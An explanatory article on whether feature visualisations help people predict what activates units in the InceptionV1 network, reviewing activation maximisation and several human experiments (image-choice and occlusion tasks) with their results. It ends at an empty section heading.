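# Do feature visualisations help people understand what activates a convolutional network? The evidence from human studies

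## What feature visualisations are and what they are said to show

A feature visualisation is a synthetic image that an algorithm adjusts, step by step, until one part of an image-recognition network responds to it very strongly. Researchers in interpretability, the field that tries to explain how neural networks arrive at their outputs, use these images to work out what the inner parts of a network respond to. Some show recognisable things, such as fur, balls or animal heads, and others are hard to name. Proponents say that these images isolate what causes a part of the network to respond, and that ordinary photographs cannot do this. Since 2020 researchers have tested this claim by showing people feature visualisations and asking them to predict how the network will respond to new images.

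### InceptionV1 and its units

Most of the experiments use InceptionV1, a convolutional network also known as GoogLeNet, which Szegedy, Liu and colleagues built for the 2014 ImageNet competition and described in *Going Deeper with Convolutions* (2014). The network takes in a colour photograph as a grid of 224 × 224 pixels, with three numbers for each pixel, and passes it through a stack of layers. In a convolutional layer, a small filter slides across the grid. At each position it multiplies the numbers beneath it by a set of weights and adds up the products, and the layer replaces any negative sum with zero. This produces a new grid with large numbers wherever the photograph contains the pattern that fits the filter's weights. A layer has many filters, and the grid each one produces is called a channel. Filters in the next layer take all of these channels as input, so they can respond to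 combinations of the patterns detected by the previous layer.

InceptionV1 has 22 layers with weights, most of them in nine "Inception modules". Each module runs 1 × 1, 3 × 3 and 5 × 5 filters side by side, along with a pooling branch that first keeps only the largest value in each small neighbourhood. The first module outputs 256 channels on a 28 × 28 grid, and the last outputs 1,024 channels on a 7 × 7 grid. The modules, which researchers label mixed3a to mixed5b, contain about 5,500 channels in total. A final layer turns the output of the last module into 1,000 scores, one for each object category.

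A *unit*, in what follows, is one channel, and its *activation* is the average of the numbers in its grid. If $A_u(x)$ is the grid of height $H$ and width $W$ that channel $u$ produces for the image $x$, then

$$a_u(x) = \frac{1}{HW}\sum_{i,j} A_u(x)_{ij}.$$

The average discards position, so a strong response in one corner can give the same number as a weak response everywhere. The first human studies used the grid as it was before the layer sets negative values to zero, so an image can also give a unit a negative activation.

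The weights come from training. *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues, 2014) describes the competition behind the dataset, and "trained on ImageNet" usually means trained on its 2012 edition. That edition has about 1.2 million training photographs in 1,000 categories, according to *Training Convolutional Networks with Web Images* (2018), and another 50,000 for validation. *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021) points out that 118 of the categories are dog breeds, which probably helps explain why dogs come up so often in this literature. Training only pushes the network towards the right category. Nobody specifies what each unit should respond to, so anyone who wants to know has to find out afterwards.

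### What photographs leave open

The obvious way to find out what activates a unit is to run a large collection of photographs through the network, rank them by the unit's activation and look at the highest-ranked ones. Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues (2020), in *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization*, ranked the 50,000 validation photographs and drew on at most the top 200 for each unit, or 0.4% of the set. Such top-ranked photographs are called *natural examples*. They are easy to find and need no tuning.

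Suppose that the natural examples for a unit all show dogs' faces. The unit may respond to the whole face or to the eyes alone. Either would produce much the same list of examples, because the two features nearly always occur together. More photographs of the same sort would therefore not show which feature activates the unit.

Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues (2021), in *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?*, use this case to explain what people hope to get from a synthetic image. An algorithm that builds an image from scratch can draw an eye without a dog around it. If the eye alone activates the unit, adding the rest of the face doesn't increase the activation, so the image should contain eyes and little else. If the unit responds only to the whole face, a face should appear. The first human studies test the method of Olah, Mordvintsev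 and Schubert (2017), who claim more generally in *Feature Visualization* that optimisation "separates the things causing behavior from things that merely correlate with the causes".

### Making an image from noise

The technique is called activation maximisation, and Dumitru Erhan and colleagues introduced it in 2009. Training a network holds the photographs fixed and adjusts the weights. Activation maximisation holds the weights fixed and adjusts the image. The algorithm starts from random noise and computes the chosen unit's activation. It then computes the gradient, which gives, for every pixel value, the rate at which the activation would rise if that value rose slightly. It moves the whole image a small step in that direction and repeats the procedure on the result. With a step size $\eta$, the target and the update are

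$$x^{*} = \arg\max_x a_u(x), \qquad x_{t+1} = x_t + \eta\,\nabla_x a_u(x_t).$$

In this bare form the method doesn't work. Olah and colleagues found that it produces an image full of noise and fine repetitive patterns, though the unit responds strongly to it. They relate these patterns to adversarial examples, which are images altered in ways that people barely notice but that mislead a network. They say they don't fully understand why the patterns form, but layers that skip or pool positions seem to be part of the cause, since they create checkerboard patterns in the gradient.

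Practical methods therefore add a regulariser, a constraint or penalty that favours images with a more natural structure. In a general form, the target becomes

$$x^{*} = \arg\max_x \; \mathbb{E}_{\tau}\big[a_u(\tau(x))\big] - \lambda R(x),$$

where $R(x)$ is a penalty, $\lambda$ sets its weight, and $\tau$ is a small random transformation of the image, over which the algorithm averages.

The penalty usually targets fine detail. $R(x)$ might grow with the differences between neighbouring pixels, or the algorithm might blur the image at each step, which has a similar effect. Both methods reduce noise but also weaken genuine edges. The transformations require the image to keep activating the unit after a small shift, rotation or change of size, which tends to remove patterns that depend on exact pixel positions. A much stronger constraint is a learned prior, a second model trained on real images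 that keeps the search close to them. It produces the most realistic images, but a viewer may be unable to tell whether a detail came from the network under study or from the second model.

Olah and colleagues relied on transformations and a change of coordinates for most of their images. Their algorithm adjusts the image's spatial frequencies rather than its pixels, with the frequencies scaled so that all carry equal energy and the correlations between colours removed. This changes which direction is steepest and reduces fine-grained noise. Each image took 2,560 steps with Adam, a standard optimisation algorithm, at a learning rate of 0.05. At every step the algorithm padded the image, shifted it by up to 16 pixels, rescaled it by up to 5%, rotated it by up to 5 degrees, shifted it again by up to 8 pixels and cropped the padding. Borowski, Zimmermann and their colleagues adopted these settings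 for the images they showed to people.

A single run gives a single image, while a unit may respond to several kinds of content. Olah and colleagues deal with this by optimising several images together and adding a *diversity term* that rewards differences between them. For each image $x_a$ they compute a Gram matrix from the channels of a layer,

$$G^{(a)}_{ij} = \sum_{p} A_i(x_a)_p \, A_j(x_a)_p,$$

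where $p$ runs over all positions in the grid. An entry is large when channels $i$ and $j$ respond strongly at the same positions, so the matrix records which patterns occur together and ignores where they occur. The diversity term is then

$$C_{\text{diversity}} = -\sum_a \sum_{b \neq a} \frac{\operatorname{vec}(G^{(a)}) \cdot \operatorname{vec}(G^{(b)})}{\lVert\operatorname{vec}(G^{(a)})\rVert \, \lVert\operatorname{vec}(G^{(b)})\rVert},$$

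where $\operatorname{vec}$ writes a matrix out as one long list of numbers. The fraction is the cosine similarity of two images, and it equals 1 when they contain the same mixture of patterns. The algorithm maximises this term jointly with the activations, which pushes the images apart in texture and style while each of them still activates the unit.

In one example, a single optimised image for unit 143 of mixed4a contained two eyes and downward curves, which suggested that the unit responds to the top of a dog's head. The diverse set included images without eyes and one with upward curves, and Olah and colleagues concluded that the unit responds mostly to the texture of fur. Photographs that activated the unit broadly supported this, including one of a spoon with a texture and colour close to those of dog fur. The example complicates the simple claim that an optimised image shows what causes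 a unit to respond. The first image included eyes that the unit did not need, and it took more images to correct that impression and photographs to check the correction. Olah and colleagues also warn that the diversity term can make unrelated things, such as eyes, appear in an image, so it is an imperfect remedy.

### Doubts about what the image shows

The regulariser is the most obvious worry. Without it, the method produces noisy images that also activate the unit. Researchers sensibly discard these images because such patterns don't occur in real photographs and people learn nothing from them. The finished image therefore reflects a human decision about what images should look like as well as the unit's behaviour. Zimmermann and colleagues note that this may affect how faithfully the image shows what activates the unit.

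You can infer little about the rest of a function from the location of its maximum. Suppose two units both peak on a dog's eye, but one responds to nothing else, while the other also reaches 70% of its peak on car wheels. Activation maximisation could produce the same image for both, even though they would respond differently to photographs of a street. Adding a diversity term to the optimisation may or may not produce images that include wheels.

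Borowski and colleagues measured activations in InceptionV1 and found that synthetic images almost always activate a unit about ten times as strongly as its natural examples do. When they stopped the optimisation early, at the level that photographs reach, the resulting images had little contrast and hardly resembled anything meaningful. The synthetic images that people find readable therefore show what activates a unit far more strongly than real photographs do.

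The published images may also have been atypical, since authors tend to pick units that look good on the page. Olah and colleagues themselves show a unit that responds to cats, foxes and cars. Researchers now call such units polysemantic. An image can be misleading in some respects and still help a person predict what a unit will do, and experiments can measure whether it does.

### Testing by prediction

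Such an experiment needs a workable definition of causal understanding. Zimmermann and colleagues take theirs from *Causality* (2009), by the computer scientist Judea Pearl. Understanding the causal relation between two variables means understanding how changes in one, called interventions when they are deliberate, affect the other. Someone who understands a unit in this sense can predict how a change to the image changes the unit's activation. For example, if a unit responds to dogs' eyes, that person should be able to predict that covering the eyes will cut its activation sharply and that covering an ear will hardly affect it.

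The tests derive from two proposals by Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017), in *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*. In *forward simulation*, a person sees an explanation and an input and predicts the model's output. In *counterfactual simulation*, the person also sees the output and says how the input must change to produce a different one. Because free answers are hard to collect and score in bulk, Hase and Bansal (2020), in *Evaluating Explainable AI*, instead asked people to predict the output for an input that had already been edited. Zimmermann and colleagues simplified the second task differently, by offering two edits and asking which leaves the activation higher.

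The difference between these tasks matters for the claim about causes. Someone who wrongly believes that a unit responds to whole dogs' faces, when it responds to eyes, will still pick a photograph of a dog over one of a bridge. People can therefore pass a forward simulation test on ordinary photographs by knowing only what correlates with the unit's activation. Only a test that separates the eye from the face, by covering one part of the picture, would expose the mistake.

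A simpler course would be to ask people how clear or convincing they find an image. Doshi-Velez and Kim complained in 2017 that much of the field already judged explanations by some version of "you'll know it when you see it". The weakness of a rating is that an explanation can be clear and wrong, and the person giving the rating has no way to notice. A prediction can be checked against the network. It succeeds only if the explanation is true of the model and the person has grasped it, which is why *Towards a Unified Framework for Evaluating Explanations* (2024) treats simulation as a test of faithfulness and intelligibility together. (The cost is that a poor score does not reveal which of the two was missing.)

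Hase and Bansal compared ratings with predictions. They had 32 trained undergraduates predict the outputs of models that classified film reviews and records of people's incomes, and also rate each explanation from 1 to 7 on whether it showed why the system "thought what it did". They found no clear link between the ratings and the accuracy of the predictions. For the film reviews, a rating of 5 instead of 4 went with a change in accuracy somewhere between a fall of 2.9 percentage points and a rise of 5.2. A combination of four explanation methods earned some of the highest ratings but brought no clear improvement in prediction. The study was small and involved no images, and the researchers say they have not ruled out a link. It is still a good reason not to accept ratings as a substitute for testing predictions.

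The experiments on feature visualisations use a *forced choice*, in which participants must pick one of two options, so guessing gives 50% accuracy on average. (Doshi-Velez and Kim use "binary forced choice" to mean choosing the better of two explanations, which is a kind of rating.) Accuracy above 50% does not by itself show that an explanation helped. In Hase and Bansal's counterfactual test, where guessing would also have given 50%, people averaged 63% before they had seen any explanation. Measuring an explanation's effect therefore requires comparing predictions made with and without it. *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026) uses the same before-and-after design for explanations of language models. With images, a person who knows nothing about a unit can still guess that covering the main object in a photograph will matter more than covering a patch of sky. Studies of feature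 visualisations therefore include a *no-reference condition*, in which participants see the query images but no explanation, and attribute to the visualisations only the accuracy above that baseline.

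## Predicting which of two images activates a unit

Borowski and colleagues ran what they believe to be the first experiments on how well people can predict the responses of units inside a network. Earlier human studies had dealt with a network's final output. The experiments compared feature visualisations with natural examples, which the researchers regarded as a simple baseline that a purpose-built method should beat. People did better with the natural examples than with feature visualisations, by ten percentage points in the first experiment and nineteen in the second.

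### One trial

In each trial of the *image-choice task*, a participant sees two sets of nine reference images for a single unit. The images on the right of the screen activate the unit very strongly, and those on the left give it the lowest activations. Two photographs, the query images, appear in the centre, one from each extreme of the unit's activation. The participant has to pick the one that activates the unit strongly.

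The conditions differ only in their reference images. In the synthetic condition, the algorithm of Olah and colleagues generates all 18 references, the ones on the right to raise the unit's activation and the ones on the left to lower it. In the natural condition, the references are photographs from the top and bottom of the unit's ranking. The no-reference condition has none. The query images are real photographs in every condition.

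Each query image has its own row of numbers from 1 (not confident) to 3 (very confident), so one click records both the choice and the participant's confidence. There is no time limit, but the computer records how long the answer takes. A green frame then appears around the correct image. This feedback lets people improve as they go, and lay participants in particular said it had helped them find new strategies. The researchers explained the task to lay participants without mentioning activations. They described the images on the right as the "favorite images" of a computer program and asked which of the two photographs in the centre would be another favourite.

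The query images are extreme cases. The weakly activating one always comes from the bottom 20 of the 50,000 ranked photographs. The researchers had meant to use the top 200, but a small programming error limited them to the top 110. The strongly activating query always comes from ranks 91 to 110, which is still within the top quarter of one per cent. Different participants saw different photographs, and no participant saw the same query images for a unit in two conditions, so nobody could answer from memory.

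The researchers included a few *catch trials*, in which one query image was a copy of a reference image, to check that participants were paying attention. Participants missed 2 of 180 catch trials in the first experiment and 13 of 736 in the second, and the researchers saw no need to exclude anyone's data.

### The first experiment

The ten participants in Experiment I all knew about convolutional networks, and most also knew about feature visualisation. They completed trials on 45 units of InceptionV1 in each of the three conditions. The researchers drew 36 of these units at random, one from each of the four branches of each of the nine Inception modules. They picked the other nine by hand because their visualisations were easy to interpret. Half of the participants saw the synthetic references first and half saw the natural ones first, with no-reference trials before and after.

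Without references, accuracy was close to the 50% expected from guessing. It rose to 82 ± 4% with synthetic references (feature visualisations) and 92 ± 2% with natural ones (photographs). The ranges show two standard errors either side of the average over participants.

Participants scored low without references because two unrelated photographs give no hint of which one an arbitrary unit prefers. Nearly all the accuracy above 50% in the other two conditions must therefore come from the references, so feature visualisations helped a great deal on this task compared with no explanation.

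On the trials they got right, participants also chose the highest confidence rating much more often with natural references and answered about 3.7 seconds faster on average. Their higher accuracy therefore did not come from taking more time.

Participants did better with natural references in most layers and in all four types of branch, but results for single units were less consistent. For unit 451 of mixed4d, four of the ten participants chose correctly with synthetic references, while nine did with natural ones. For unit 844 of mixed5b, the result was the opposite, with four correct answers from natural references and nine from synthetic ones. Ten answers per unit are too few to say much about either, but natural references evidently don't always work better. The researchers attributed the difficulty in both cases to the diversity of the reference images, which made a common feature hard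 to find.

The units that everyone got right tended to respond to clear parts of objects or to simple shapes. The researchers found no tendency for synthetic images to work best in the early layers, where low-level patterns such as stripes dominate, although they had expected one. One unit in mixed3a appeared to distinguish horizontal from vertical stripes, which was obvious in its natural references but hard to see in the synthetic ones. The researchers suspect that this was partly caused by the diversity term and by optimisation settings that they had not adjusted for each layer.

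Borowski and colleagues say they were often surprised when participants picked the right image, and they don't know how participants did it. For one unit in mixed4a, for example, the weakly activating synthetic images contained eyes and shapes like limbs, while the strongly activating ones contained eyes and earthy colours. One participant had to judge a photograph of a frog, which resembles both sets. Yet eight of the ten participants answered correctly for this unit with synthetic references.

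All ten participants judged the same 45 units, out of more than 5,000 in the network. The ranges of two or four points around these averages therefore indicate how much the results might change with ten other participants, but not with 45 other units.

### Changing the number of reference images

Experiment II tested more units and more people than Experiment I. It had 23 participants (10 experts and 13 lay people) and 80 randomly drawn units from five of the nine modules. Twenty of these units had appeared in Experiment I. The researchers varied whether people saw one or nine references of each kind, and whether weakly activating images accompanied the strongly activating ones. Unlike Experiment I, it had no condition without references.

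With the full set of nine strongly and nine weakly activating images, accuracy was 91 ± 3% for natural references and 72 ± 4% for synthetic ones. The natural score is nearly the same as in Experiment I, while the synthetic score is ten points lower. Borowski and colleagues treat the experiment as a replication and don't discuss the drop. The new units and the absence of hand-picked ones may each explain some of it.

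People shown only one strongly activating image scored 73 ± 4% when it was a photograph and 64 ± 5% when it was synthetic (the paper's abstract gives 65%). The two ranges meet at 69%, so this gap is less certain than the others, but people scored higher with photographs in all four arrangements.

People did no better with a single synthetic image than with a single photograph, and probably did worse. This is unexpected if, as proponents claim, a synthetic image contains only what activates the unit, because its advantage should then be greatest when each explanation consists of one image. A photograph contains many things that have nothing to do with the unit, and a viewer who sees only one can't tell which things matter. With nine photographs, the viewer can discard whatever they don't share, so it is unsurprising that scores with photographs rose by 18 points between the smallest and largest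 sets of references. Scores with synthetic images rose by only about 8 points.

The weakly activating images also helped, and three participants stressed their importance in interviews afterwards. A few participants in the first experiment had explained that the choice was trivial once they could recognise the weakly activating query image. Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2026) later measured this shortcut in *Capability ≠ Interpretability*.

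### Experts, chosen units and impressions

The researchers expected experts to do better than lay people, but found no significant difference (p = 0.44). Both groups did much better with natural references. Groups of 10 and 13 are too small to rule out a modest advantage for experts, and when the researchers divided the experts by experience, some subgroups contained only one person. Still, knowing how a convolutional network works evidently isn't necessary for this task. Participants mentioned looking for colours, edges, repeated patterns, orientations and small objects, which anyone can compare by eye.

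Experiment I also tested whether published visualisations make the method look better than it is because authors choose the clearest ones. Accuracy was slightly higher for the nine hand-picked units than for random ones. The difference was not significant for synthetic references (p = 0.18) or natural references (p = 0.59) alone, but it was significant when the two were analysed together (p = 0.035). Borowski and colleagues conclude that any effect is small. This is mildly reassuring about the published images, though nine units, all from the pooling branches, are a small sample. Even for the hand-picked units, accuracy was higher with natural references than with synthetic ones.

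In a separate task, participants judged how intuitive the synthetic images were. They saw synthetic images and photographs that strongly activated the same unit, and rated on a slider from −100 to +100 how well the synthetic images explained the photographs. The researchers chose three units, one each from a low, a middle and a high layer, that Olah and colleagues had presented as especially interpretable, which should have favoured high ratings. The ratings varied enormously from person to person and averaged near zero. In Experiment II, participants rated the images again at the end, after more than a hundred trials, and the average had risen significantly for only one of the three units.

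In conversation, some participants called certain visualisations intuitive and others impossible to match to any concept. A few found them exhausting. Four said that their first gut feeling was more reliable than further thought. Participants still performed far above chance, so people can get real information from feature visualisations even when they give them lukewarm ratings. Hase and Bansal's study of text and tabular data had given the same reason for caution about ratings.

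### The replication online

Zimmermann and colleagues repeated the comparison on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do short tasks for pay. They wanted to run their occlusion study there, so they used a task whose result they already knew to check whether people working unsupervised at home would give usable answers.

They chose the number of participants with a *power analysis*, which calculates how likely an experiment is to detect an effect of a given size. They assumed that online answers would be noisier than those from the laboratory, and aimed for an 80% chance of detecting an effect half as large as the original one. This led to 130 people in each condition, or 260 in total, compared with ten in Experiment I.

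Each person saw either synthetic or natural references and completed nine main trials, which covered only the nine units from the 3 × 3 branches of the original experiment. For every laboratory participant, 13 people online received the same set of main trials. The replication therefore tests whether the result holds for other people in another setting, but not whether it holds for other units.

Before collecting any data, the researchers also set rules for rejecting careless answers. A participant had to get two of three catch trials right, choose each side of the screen at least once, spend at least 15 seconds on the instructions and take between 90 and 600 seconds overall. When someone failed, they discarded that person's data and offered the same trials to someone else.

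Accuracy was 84 ± 3% with natural references and 65 ± 3% with synthetic ones. The table compares these figures with those from the laboratory.

| Experiment | Participants | Units | Reference images | Synthetic | Natural |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experiment I | 10 | 45 | 9 strongly and 9 weakly activating | 82 ± 4% | 92 ± 2% |
| Experiment II | 23 | 80 | 9 strongly and 9 weakly activating | 72 ± 4% | 91 ± 3% |
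| Experiment II | 23 | 80 | 1 strongly activating | 64 ± 5% | 73 ± 4% |
| Online replication | 260 | 9 | as in Experiment I | 65 ± 3% | 84 ± 3% |

The advantage of natural examples is well established for this task, but its size is less certain. Zimmermann and colleagues found that the difference in accuracy was 2.1 times as large online as in the laboratory. When they compared odds (the ratio of right to wrong answers) instead, it was 1.35 times as large, so part of the apparent increase comes from the choice of measure. Across the three experiments, participants given a full set of references scored between 84% and 92% with natural examples, and between 65% and 82% with feature visualisations. The 82% comes from the abstract of Borowski and colleagues' paper, and the two later estimates are both well below it.

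It is unclear why people did so much worse online with the synthetic images. They answered faster than the laboratory participants did in that condition and seemed more confident. Perhaps feature visualisations take patience to interpret, and people doing short paid tasks have little reason to be patient. The design may also have contributed. Laboratory participants, unlike those online, saw the same units in both conditions, so those who began with photographs may have carried over some idea of what the units respond to.

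### Whether photographs have an unfair advantage

An obvious objection is that natural references might lead to better predictions because they resemble the query images, even if they reveal no more about the unit. Both come from the same collection, and the strongly activating queries are close to the references in the same ranking. A viewer can match a photograph of a dog to other photographs of dogs at a glance. Matching it to a synthetic image takes more interpretation, because the synthetic image may contain scattered fragments of fur and eyes in strange colours.

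Borowski and colleagues anticipate this objection. They reply that real photographs are the proper test because people who want to explain a network mostly want to know how it responds to them. They also point out that proponents see it as an advantage that feature visualisations need not resemble photographs, since this is supposed to let them show more precisely what a unit responds to. If so, the extra precision should help people predict responses to photographs, but it did not.

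This is a good defence of the choice of query images. Someone who wants to know which photographs will strongly activate a unit should look at its natural examples first, whatever the reason for their advantage. The replies don't establish that reason. The synthetic images may contain less information about how the unit treats photographs, or they may contain as much in a form that people find harder to use. The experiment can't distinguish between these possibilities because it only measures whether people answer correctly.

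The simplest version of the objection is that participants merely match object categories. For their later occlusion study, Zimmermann and colleagues chose new photographs for 18 of the same units and counted how many of each unit's natural references had the same ImageNet label as the query image. Few did, so it is unlikely that people could do well just by matching categories. But ImageNet labels each breed of dog separately, so nine references and a query image could all show dogs and still have different labels. Participants may therefore have relied on broader visual similarity.

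A fairer comparison might use synthetic images that look more like photographs. Borowski and colleagues found that stopping the optimisation early does not produce such images. They tested only the method of Olah and colleagues, and say other methods might give different results.

### Why the scores are close to an upper bound

The researchers made the task easy because they wanted to estimate the most that feature visualisations could do for people. They gave participants many reference images, unlimited time, feedback and a choice between opposite extremes. For any one unit, the two query images came from a pool of 40 photographs (0.08% of the collection), 20 from each extreme.

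Most practical questions about a unit concern this middle range. Someone might want to know whether an ordinary street scene activates a unit more than an ordinary kitchen does, when neither is near the top of the ranking. The activations would be closer together, and the relevant pattern might be faint in both images or limited to a small region. A person who has learnt what the extremes look like could well be unable to tell which image activates the unit more. Borowski and colleagues say that their result may not hold for less extreme query images, and they planned to test pairs with more similar activations.

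*Don't trust your eyes* (2023) studies the reliability of feature visualisations using deliberately manipulated networks, measurements and theory. It describes the image-choice task as an easier version of predicting a unit's response to a random image. It also proves that, without strong assumptions about a function, nobody can reliably predict from its maximum and minimum which of the two its value for another input will be closer to. This is consistent with an accuracy of 82%, because an observer can still be right about particular functions. The proof shows only that for each of these there is another function, with the same maximum and minimum, about which the observer would be wrong.

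InceptionV1's units could be ones whose functions people can guess, perhaps because training on photographs tends to produce such functions. In that case the scores reflect a fact about this network and these photographs that a viewer cannot check from the visualisations. A high score on 45 units is evidence that people can predict other units of the same network under the same easy conditions, but much weaker evidence about a network trained differently, though two members of the team, with a colleague, have since used the same task on nine networks.

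"Upper bound" is a loose description, because settings tuned to each layer might produce better synthetic images, and participants might do better if they knew where in the network a unit was. The gap between the two types of reference is not an upper bound, because a harder task could make it wider or narrower. The 92% score with natural references is already close to the maximum of 100%, which leaves little room for a larger advantage.

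### Recognising a pattern without knowing the cause

On their project page, Borowski and colleagues write that they are really only asking participants which image in the centre is more similar to those on the right. Participants can answer that without any idea of what causes the unit to respond.

A participant who thinks a unit responds to dogs' faces, when it responds only to the eyes, will nearly always choose correctly here. The strongly activating query image comes from the same part of the ranking as the natural references, so it very likely contains everything they share, and the weakly activating one probably contains none of it. Extreme query images therefore rarely show whether a participant has identified exactly what activates the unit.

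The same holds for synthetic references. If the algorithm had isolated the eyes, a participant who understood this would pick the photograph of a dog, as would everyone else, so identifying the cause correctly wouldn't improve their score on the image-choice task. The result therefore can neither confirm nor refute the claim that feature visualisations separate causes from things that merely accompany them. But it does undermine the idea that such a separation, if it exists, makes the visualisations the better guide to which photographs activate a unit.

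Two of the researchers' later publications treat these questions separately. *Toward Understanding Visual Perception in Machines with Human Psychophysics* (2022), a doctoral thesis that includes both studies, describes the image-choice study as a test of "general informativeness" and the occlusion study as a test of "causal understanding", and stresses that a claim has to match the experiment behind it. Zimmermann and colleagues built the occlusion task around two altered copies of one photograph, so that participants have to know which part of the picture matters. The advantage that natural examples had in the image-choice task disappeared in this one.

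## Predicting the effect of covering part of an image

The occlusion task grew out of comments on the image-choice study from reviewers and others, including Chris Olah, whose visualisation method the study had tested. A plain square covers a different part of each of the two copies of a photograph, so their overall resemblance to the references helps little. Zimmermann and colleagues found that people chose correctly in about 67% of trials when they saw either feature visualisations or photographs, and in 60% when they saw no references.

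### One trial

An algorithm starts with a photograph $x$ that activates a unit $u$ more strongly than almost any other. It places a square of 90 × 90 pixels on the photograph, fills the square with the average colour of the pixels underneath, and computes the unit's activation for the result. It does this for every possible position of the square. A photograph 224 pixels wide and high has room for 135 positions in each direction, or 18,225 in all. If $x^{(p)}$ is the photograph with the square at position $p$, the algorithm looks for

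$$p^{+} = \arg\max_p \, a_u\big(x^{(p)}\big), \qquad p^{-} = \arg\min_p \, a_u\big(x^{(p)}\big).$$

The copies with the square at $p^{+}$ and at $p^{-}$ are the query images. The correct answer is the copy with the square at $p^{+}$, because it activates the unit more strongly.

If a unit responds to dogs' eyes and the photograph shows a dog in a garden, its activation will be lowest when the square covers the eyes and highest when the square covers an irrelevant area, such as the lawn.

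The participant sees nine reference images that strongly activate the unit on the left of the screen. Unlike the image-choice task, this one includes no weakly activating references. The original photograph appears at the top right, with the two covered copies below it, and the participant again answers by clicking a confidence rating under one of the copies. The instructions explain the task with a photograph of a bird, a dog and some water, next to synthetic images full of bird-like shapes. For this example, the researchers placed the squares by hand, one over the bird and one over the dog. The right choice is the copy with the dog hidden.

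According to the project page of Zimmermann and colleagues, participants have to work out what seems important in the reference images and then choose the copy of the photograph that still contains as much of it as possible. They can go wrong by misreading the references or by failing to find the same thing in the photograph.

### Units, photographs and references

The study used 18 randomly drawn units from Experiment I of the earlier study, one from the 3 × 3 branch and one from the pooling branch of each of the nine Inception modules. The researchers ranked a random half of ImageNet's training set, 599,552 images, by each unit's activation. The top 20 images were the photographs to be covered, and the next in the ranking were the natural references. These 20 photographs were even more extreme than the query photographs in the image-choice task, since they came from roughly the top one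 in 30,000 images.

The researchers made 20 image sets for each unit and used ten of them, each with its own query photograph. There were five conditions:

- *Synthetic*: nine feature visualisations, made with the method of Olah and colleagues and its diversity term.
- *Natural*: nine strongly activating photographs.
- *Mixed*: five photographs and four feature visualisations.
- *Blurred*: the same photographs as in the natural condition, with everything blurred except one square of 90 × 90 pixels. An algorithm chose the position of the sharp square that gave the highest activation, so the image points to the region that matters most.
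- *None*: no references, only the query images.

Fifty people took part online in each condition, five for each image set. Each person answered one trial for each of the 18 units, plus three catch trials. Each condition therefore has 900 main answers, but only 50 for each unit.

### Who took part, and whose answers counted

The online participants came from Amazon Mechanical Turk, where the researchers had already reproduced the result of the image-choice task. Before the main trials, participants practised in blocks of four easy trials, with feedback, until they got a whole block right. They received no feedback in the main trials.

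The researchers fixed five rules before they collected any data. They rejected anyone who

- needed more than five attempts at the practice block;
- got fewer than two of the three catch trials right;
- always chose the same side of the screen;
- spent less than 20 seconds on the instructions;
- took less than 90 seconds or more than 900 seconds overall.

In total 323 people took part online, and the analysis uses the 250 who passed.

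The no-reference condition had looser rules. Its minimum times were shorter, presumably because there was less to look at. More importantly, its participants did not have to answer a practice block correctly, since practice trials have no obvious answer without references. Everyone in the other four conditions had therefore shown that they could do easy trials, and some had practised more. This may slightly exaggerate the benefit of having references, but it does not affect the comparison between synthetic and natural references, where both groups had the same rules.

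The study's first two authors also did the task as experts, answering all ten image sets in all five conditions. Zimmermann and colleagues treat their scores as an upper bound for people, because the two knew the task thoroughly and had good reason to try hard. Unlike the other participants, they had already labelled the query photographs for another part of the study, and by the end they had seen each one six times. They always did the no-reference condition first, and the mixed and blurred conditions last.

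### Accuracy with and without references

The table gives the scores that Zimmermann and colleagues report. The ranges again show two standard errors either side of the average.

| Reference images | Online participants | Experts | Time per answer (online) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic | 67 ± 4% | 69 ± 5% | 7.1 s |
| Natural | 67 ± 3% | 73 ± 3% | 6.1 s |
| Mixed | 67 ± 3% | 68 ± 4% | 7.8 s |
| Blurred | 66 ± 3% | 70 ± 4% | 9.0 s |
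| None | 60 ± 3% | 62 ± 3% | 3.9 s |

(The abstract of Zimmermann and colleagues gives 68 ± 4% for synthetic references, one point more than the body of the paper. The difference is of no consequence.)

Online participants without references scored significantly lower than those in each of the other four conditions (Mann–Whitney test, p < 0.05). This test ranks the participants of two groups together by score and checks whether one group tends to rank higher. By the same test, scores did not differ significantly between any two types of reference.

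Feature visualisations therefore help people predict the effect of covering part of an image, but not by much. People scored 67% with them and 60% with no explanation, where guessing would give 50%. In Experiment I of the image-choice task, where guessing would also give 50%, people with synthetic references scored 82%.

Lack of effort is an unlikely explanation for the low, similar scores. The researchers give several reasons, the best of which is that experts scored only one to six points higher than the online participants. People also spent longer on each answer when they had references to study, and several left comments such as "I did my best". The catch trials also suggest that people were paying attention.

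### How far simple rules get

People without references must have been using something to reach 60%. Zimmermann and colleagues tried four rules that need no knowledge of the unit.

The simplest rule keeps the centre of the photograph visible by choosing the copy whose square lies further from the middle. It was right 49% of the time, which is no better than guessing. Another rule chooses the copy whose square hides the more uniform region, such as a patch of sky, based on how much the pixels vary. It was right 63% of the time. A third uses DeepGaze IIE, a model that predicts where people look in a picture, to keep the more eye-catching region visible. It was right 61% of the time.

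The remaining rule is to choose the copy in which the square hides less of the most prominent object. Three of the researchers judged this by eye. In about a third of the 180 trials (18 units with ten photographs each), they couldn't identify a clear main object or agree on the answer, so they scored those trials as random guesses. Averaged over the three judges, the rule's accuracy was 63 ± 1%.

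The paper's appendix also gives the accuracy of a majority vote among the three, which was 70 ± 2%, or about 126 of 180 trials. The vote left 58 trials to chance, which would yield about 29 correct answers, so the rule must have got about 97 of the other 122 right. Where the photograph had a clear main object, "don't hide the object" was therefore correct about 80% of the time, for units drawn at random from all levels of the network.

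The rule's 70% is not fairly comparable with the 67% for people with visualisations, because a vote among several participants would probably also do better than the average participant. The like-for-like figure for the rule is 63%, so feature visualisations lead the best rules by only about four points. Each rule's score is based on 180 trials, so this lead could easily shrink or grow with a different selection of photographs.

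These rules succeed partly because the algorithm that makes the trials looks for the position that reduces the activation least, which in many photographs is the background. *Unlocking Feature Visualization for Deeper Networks with MAgnitude Constrained Optimization* (2023) reports an extreme form of the same problem in a pilot study with output-layer units, where people without references scored 83%. Each of those units represents an object category, so hiding the object is nearly always the wrong choice. The 18 units in the original study come from inside the network and include some that respond to textures or simple patterns, which probably explains why its baseline is much lower.

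### Whether people gave the same answers

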